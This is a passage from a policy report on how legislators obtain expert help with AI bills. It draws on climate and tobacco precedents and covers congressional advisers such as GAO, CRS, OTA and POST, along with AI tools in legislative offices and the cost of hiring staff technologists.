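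In June 2026, ministers asked Parliament to approve the carbon budget for 2038 to 2042. It would bring emissions about 87 percent below the 1990 level, according to the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026). He is David's brother and had also accepted the 80 percent target in 2008. The House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about energy prices and lost industry (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The Commons approved the budget the next day by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026).

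Those votes take place because the Act requires both houses to approve each budget. Ministers also had more than a year to study the committee's advice and could have chosen another figure. This check has sometimes been weak. The previous budget passed without a full Commons debate, according to *Analysis* by ECIU, a British energy and climate think tank. But an advocacy group's idea now has to win a new vote every few years, and voters can see which parties support it.

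### The American climate bill that failed

American environmental groups tried to settle the details of climate legislation with industry first. In 2007 several of them joined large companies in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including electric utilities, oil refiners and car makers. Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) found in *The Too Polite Revolution* that the companies wanted to shape a law they thought was coming and to keep the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating emissions itself.

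In January 2009 the partnership published a blueprint for "cap and trade", in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Federal policymakers had asked for such a detailed consensus, according to the *Summary Overview* by C2ES, a member organisation. Ten weeks after the blueprint came out, Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey released a draft bill. *"First Read" of the Waxman-Markey Energy and Climate Discussion Draft*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, another member, says the bill drew heavily on the partnership's recommendations.

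Government experts reviewed the draft early. EPA's *Waxman-Markey Discussion Draft of the American Clean Energy and Security Act* (2009) lists an economic analysis from April and a document on how revisions would change the results. In May the Congressional Research Service summarised the bill for members in Holt's *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009). The House passed the bill in June by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it, and its leaders gave up in July 2010. A lack of expert analysis therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the rushed British draft shows that a bill can succeed with less analysis at the start.

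Observers disagree about what went wrong. In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) blames private bargaining that left supporters with too little organised backing outside Washington when conservative protests began that summer. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* adds that environmentalists barely answered the protests and misjudged how far the Republican Party had moved. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) blames the policy itself for concealing what people would pay, which fits the group's preference for a tax.

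Others put more weight on conditions that no campaign controlled. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) cites research showing that interest in global warming fell where unemployment rose, and that conservative members from poor districts with high emissions did not vote for carbon limits. *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013), from the same blog, points out that most bills fail, so a failure may need no special explanation.

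Skocpol tests some of these explanations by comparing the climate bill with President Obama's health reform. The same Congress passed health reform during the same recession, despite the same Senate rule that usually requires 60 votes, so neither the economy nor the rule was enough to stop a large bill. Health reformers also made deals with industry, including drug companies, so private bargaining can't have defeated the climate bill by itself. Skocpol thinks health reform passed because its supporters organised around the country. However, Democrats from coal states had a particular reason to resist a carbon limit, and comparing one success with one failure can't separate the effect of that resistance from the effect of organising.

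Bartosiewicz and Miley report that utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying in the two years before Obama took office, while environmental groups spent about $35 million. The environmental groups relied on a few rich donors and foundations that had agreed on a strategy. The journalists, whose study an environmental foundation commissioned, argue that relying on these funders drew the groups towards a plan chosen in advance instead of letting them look for alternatives. The Center for AI Policy's dependence on a few funders carried a similar risk.

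### Privately paid lawyers for state attorneys general

Climate donors have also paid for public lawyers. In 2017 Bloomberg's foundation gave New York University's law school about $6 million to start the State Energy and Environmental Impact Center. State attorneys general could apply for a lawyer to work on energy and environmental cases. The university paid the lawyer's salary, and the attorney general's office directed the work. Two of these lawyers worked on Minnesota's 2020 suit accusing ExxonMobil and others of misleading the public about climate change.

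The arrangement resembles the Horizon fellowship, except that attorneys general bring cases against particular companies and people. Letting a donor pay for a prosecutor's time on one subject therefore raises a question of fairness to the defendant that funding a legislative fellow does not. Critics made that argument, and in 2019 Virginia's legislature barred its attorney general from using privately paid lawyers. Supporters replied that the lawyers answered only to the states. The defendant's lawyers and a judge can also test a prosecutor's work, whereas nobody has to oppose a fellow's memo to a senator.

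### How far the comparison with AI holds

The tobacco record is most relevant to the federal AI proposals that would override state laws. These proposals involve the same trade that Congress made in 1965, a national rule now in exchange for less freedom to pass stricter rules later. The 1965 ban on state advertising rules was due to expire in 1969, but Congress replaced it with one that had no end date. The House's draft AI bill would end its preemption after three years, which would limit the damage if the federal rules proved weak, but companies could lobby Congress to extend the preemption, as Congress did for tobacco.

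Both histories also show that a compromise can outlast the conditions that produced it. AI advances much faster than tobacco policy changed, so a definition that negotiators agree on in one session of Congress may be out of date by the next.

The comparison is weaker on the science. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and in 2007 the UN's climate panel called the warming of the planet "unequivocal". An aide could check a lobbyist's claim against those findings. Researchers have reached no comparable agreement on whether superintelligence would lead to human extinction or when anyone could build it. They can already demonstrate some dangers, such as a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, but a loss of control has not happened, so there is no data on deaths from it.

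Tobacco companies paid people to create doubt, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a question is open. But on AI, researchers with no stake in the companies also disagree, so a legislator's office can't assume, as it could with tobacco, that one side is merely hiding the facts.

Several leaders of AI companies have publicly warned that their products could be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies denied the danger of theirs for decades. Philip Morris had begun to lose badly in court by 1997, when it told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that its executives later saw advantages in the admission. A 1998 company paper cited by Glantz and colleagues described a "reasonable" system of regulation in which the government would take over informing smokers of the risks.

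A company can therefore gain from admitting a danger, and an AI developer that has warned the public may later argue in court that everyone knew the risks. But the AI leaders spoke before any such defeat in court, about harms that have mostly not occurred, and some of them are asking for rules that would cost them money. Their warnings are weak evidence of which rules they will accept, and Anthropic's draft bill, which would have made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model, is better.

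These differences make it hard to apply Article 5.3 to AI. A health ministry loses little if it stops consulting tobacco companies, because scientists can study cigarettes without their help. AI developers hold much of the evidence about their newest models, and those models also help people, so a legislator who refused to meet developers would know less about both the dangers and the benefits. Governments could still borrow narrower rules from the guidelines, such as disclosing every meeting and keeping company employees off the bodies that decide whether a model is safe.

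## Building expertise that legislators control

If company employees can't sit on a body that judges AI models, the legislature has to find experts elsewhere. The US Congress already employs some, and a member's office working on an AI bill can consult them for free. How much these experts can help depends largely on how soon the office needs an answer.

| Time available | Help an office can get | Main limit |
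|---|---|---|
| A week | Comments on draft text or questions for a hearing, sometimes within a day | Committees come before individual members |
| One to three months | Expert testimony, or a two-page brief on a technology | A brief explains the technology, not the bill's clauses |
| A year or more | A full technology assessment or an expert panel | Congress may vote before it is finished |

### Congress's own advisers

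The quickest technical help comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that its science team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills on AI and related subjects. They advised one committee for six months before it voted on several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours. Like the lobbyists in the clean-air dispute, they also write hearing questions, but GAO doesn't campaign for either side.

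Few offices use this service. In 2024 the science team gave just over 90 consultations, to more than a dozen committees and over 20 of the 535 members. GAO says it has answered every request on science and technology, so many members may not know they can ask.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, covers every subject and had a budget of $136.1 million in 2026. It had 609 employees in 2015, after losing more than a quarter of its staff in two decades, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. In 2024 it answered 75,000 requests and wrote 2,500 confidential memos. Because these memos are confidential, an aide can ask about a group's draft without the group or its opponents finding out. CRS doesn't advertise a standard response time, so the aide should agree on a deadline at the start.

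CRS is less willing than an advocacy group to say which side is right, although the 1970 law that gave it its present form required its specialists to assess whether proposals were advisable. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, published by First Branch Forecast, a newsletter that advocates a stronger Congress, describes how CRS managers grew more cautious. In 2012 CRS withdrew an analyst's report on tax policy after some members disliked its conclusions, then reissued it with the same conclusions in softer wording. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, says that reaching conclusions became "verboten". An aide who asks CRS about a licensing clause may get a fair list of arguments but no judgement of which are strongest, and lobbyists are eager to offer that judgement.

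### Experts whom the majority can cut

Public experts don't need donors, but they depend on the legislators they advise for funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies. During the debates over the Clean Air Act, OTA staff modelled air pollution so that committees could see what different provisions would do. Both parties had equal numbers on its governing board, but in 1995 a new Republican majority still stopped its funding, about $22 million a year, and made deep cuts to committee staff, GAO and CRS.

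The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for a restart, but the final budget left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration, which had studied the question for Congress, recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding an advisory office instead. GAO's science team has since taken over much of OTA's work. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* argues for a separate office, because GAO has to fit technology assessment around its main job of finding waste.

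GAO's budget is now in danger too. In 2025 the House tried and failed to cut it nearly in half, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). The next year's bill would cut GAO's funding from $811.9 million to $611.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill in May 2026 after rejecting an amendment to give GAO more, and neither chamber had passed it by the end of July.

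The same bill would require GAO to get Congress's approval before suing over money that the president refuses to spend. This suggests that the dispute is mainly about GAO's role as a watchdog, but the science team would probably lose staff too. A revived OTA would stay out of such fights, though Congress could abolish it again by deleting one line of the budget.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller than GAO's science team. Its board includes MPs, peers and outside scientists. It is best known for four-page briefings called POSTnotes. Their writers interview people in universities, industry, government and charities, then send the text to outside reviewers. First Branch Forecast calls POST the "gold standard" for openness and for working with outsiders.

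POST also relies on outside money. Research councils and learned societies pay for doctoral students to spend about three months there, and many write a POSTnote. Unlike a fellow in a member's office, these students write for the whole of Parliament, and anyone can read and criticise the result. Three months is too slow for an amendment due next week but fast enough for a subject Parliament expects to debate next session.

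### How official panels choose experts and evidence

Congressional hearings often include experts, but each party usually picks witnesses who will help its case. The Brennan Center for Justice describes a 2017 House hearing on climate science at which three witnesses doubted the scientific consensus. A Democratic aide recalled looking for "the loudest and most prolific person we can think of" to answer them. A member who knew little about the subject would have learned what the parties disagreed about, but not what most climate scientists thought.

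Official panels try to avoid this by keeping the choice of experts separate from the argument. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, publish the names of proposed panel members and invite objections before confirming them. They also check for conflicts of interest and send draft reports to outside reviewers. Federal law requires executive-branch advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and usually to meet in public. GAO sends its technology assessments to federal agencies and to experts from industry, universities, government and nonprofits.

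Panels usually gather evidence from published research, invited speakers and public submissions. Open calls can reach people who have no lobbyist. In 2019 the House Natural Resources Committee asked for comments on an environmental justice bill through an online platform, and staff used about half of them in the text. This shows that the committee considered the comments, but not whether they improved the bill.

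A panel can also examine choices that a bill's sponsor has no reason to raise, since the sponsor's analysis is there to explain why its own text is good. GAO's 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine set out 11 policy options and considerations for each. A similar study of frontier models could compare licensing, audits, liability and incident reporting before anyone had a draft to defend. The expert report behind SB 53 did part of this work for California.

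Whoever appoints a panel can still influence its answer by choosing the members or wording the question narrowly. Members are harder to choose for a panel on AI, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for AI companies, own shares in them or take grants from the donors who fund safety groups. These experts could give evidence and correct technical mistakes without writing the conclusions.

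### AI tools in legislative offices

An aide with no technologist to call can now ask an AI model to explain a bill. In 2023 the House authorised ChatGPT Plus, and the Senate authorised ChatGPT and the Microsoft and Google chatbots, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024). Both chambers limited the tools to research and evaluation. In September 2025, House leaders announced that thousands of staff would get Microsoft's Copilot. The rules change often, so an aide should check with the chamber's technology office before putting a confidential draft into any tool.

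Some House staff have built their own tools to summarise and analyse bills and find related ones, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee Chair Bice Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Modernizing Public Access*. The House also has the Comparative Print Suite, a more specialised program that shows how a bill would change existing law and how two versions of a bill differ. It is well suited to catching a small but important edit, such as the stray date in SB 1047.

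The best-known test of AI's accuracy in Congress went badly. Legislators had introduced more than 15,000 bills in the current Congress by June 2026, Legis1 reports, and CRS had fallen behind in summarising them. It tried using AI, but its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that less than 3 percent of the AI summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop (2026). This figure doesn't show how serious the faults were, because a summary could fail for misstating the law or for breaking a rule of style. CRS also has to avoid loaded words, since members of both parties will complain about them. Newer models may do much better.

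CRS requested $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists, and planned to spend 12 months comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot. AI companies release new models every few months, so the versions CRS tests will be out of date before it finishes. It would learn more from a fixed set of bills with summaries checked by its analysts, which it could use to test each new model in a few days.

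Outside groups can use the same tools. The Brennan Center quotes an advertisement for software that lets lobbyists find what matters to each client in a 2,500-page defence bill and send a dozen emails to congressional staff "without ever touching your keyboard". AI will probably speed up drafting more than checking. Suppose it cuts the time a group needs to draft a bill from 40 hours to four, and the time an aide needs to check it from ten hours to five. The group could then produce ten times as many drafts, but the aide could check only twice as many. A larger share of the help that offices receive would be finished work that nobody on the staff has checked.

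The companies that make these tools also have an interest in the bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all have to obey most of the proposed rules on frontier models, so switching between their models usually doesn't remove the conflict. There is no good public evidence that the models slant advice about AI laws. An office could check by asking a model about a clause, asking again with the clause rewritten to cover drug makers or banks, and seeing whether its objections change for no good reason.

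Confidentiality is a more practical worry, since a draft typed into a company's chatbot passes through the company's computers. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) asked Congress to pay for a platform that the Library of Congress would control. The platform would initially serve CRS and the library's cataloguers. It could handle confidential material and let the library train models on its own data. The underlying model might still come from an AI company, but the library would decide who saw the questions.

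### What a technologist would cost

Congress could also hire more people who understand AI. GAO's staff costs give a rough idea of the price. Williams Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, puts them at $736.5 million for 3,336 full-time posts in 2026, or about $221,000 each. A committee might pay a technologist more or less than that.

Fellows usually leave after a year, and newcomers take time to become useful. The table compares one employee who stays for four years with four one-year fellows on Horizon's current pay and benefits, using the minimum salary for senior fellows. It assumes each new person needs two months to learn the job.

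| | Horizon fellows | Horizon senior fellows | Committee technologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $147,000 | $207,000 | $221,000 |
| Cost to Congress per year | Nothing | Nothing | $221,000 |
| Useful months in four years | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Total cost per useful month | $14,700 | $20,700 | $19,200 |

A permanent technologist is slightly cheaper per useful month than a series of senior fellows, and about 30 percent more expensive than a series of ordinary ones. These figures exclude what Horizon spends on recruitment and training. The main difference is who pays, since a fellow costs Congress almost nothing, while a technologist's salary has to compete with everything else in its budget.

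One technologist for each of the 36 standing House and Senate committees would cost about $8 million a year, only 1 percent of GAO's 2026 funding. But the House bill for 2027 would cut most House committees' budgets by 5.4 percent, while raising funding for members' own offices by 5.9 percent, to $900 million. Split equally, the increase would give each office about $113,000, roughly half the cost of a technologist. Most members would probably spend it on the staff they already have.

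### Whether more staff would mean less outside help

The studies of copied bills found that legislators with less time and staff borrowed more text. The Brennan Center for Justice makes a similar argument about Congress, based partly on interviews with staff and scientists. But it also quotes a former member, E. Thomas Coleman, who relied on outside experts as well as staff and CRS. It accepts that Congress used outsiders to fill gaps long before the cuts of the 1990s. California's legislators also worked with sponsors, even though they had a large staff.

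More staff may even attract more lobbying. Hall and Deardorff expect groups to favour productive allies with professional staff, because their help achieves more in those offices. When Schiff and Schiff emailed state legislators about AI, those in well-resourced legislatures responded more. Trained aides also become valuable to lobbying firms, so a legislature that hires more experts may train some of its future lobbyists.

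The two views are compatible, because the effect of extra staff depends on the kind of help. In the worked example, a keen office had 100 hours and wanted to put 30 percent of its resources into AI. If its staff time rises to 150 hours and a group still matches each hour it spends on AI, the office and the group each spend 45 hours on AI instead of 30. The group supplies more help, but its share of the AI work stays at half.

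If the group instead hands over 30 hours of finished work, the larger office has 180 hours and wants to spend 54 of them on AI. Its own staff do 24 of those hours instead of nine, and the group's share falls from 77 percent to 56 percent. Extra staff would therefore reduce an office's dependence on ready-made drafts and analyses more than its dependence on a sponsor that works alongside it on a bill for months. AI is also making such drafts and analyses easier to produce.

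Nobody seems to have tested this on AI bills. If Congress goes ahead with the cuts to GAO, researchers could track whether the committees that used to send GAO draft AI bills turn to CRS, advocacy groups or companies, or stop asking for a second opinion.
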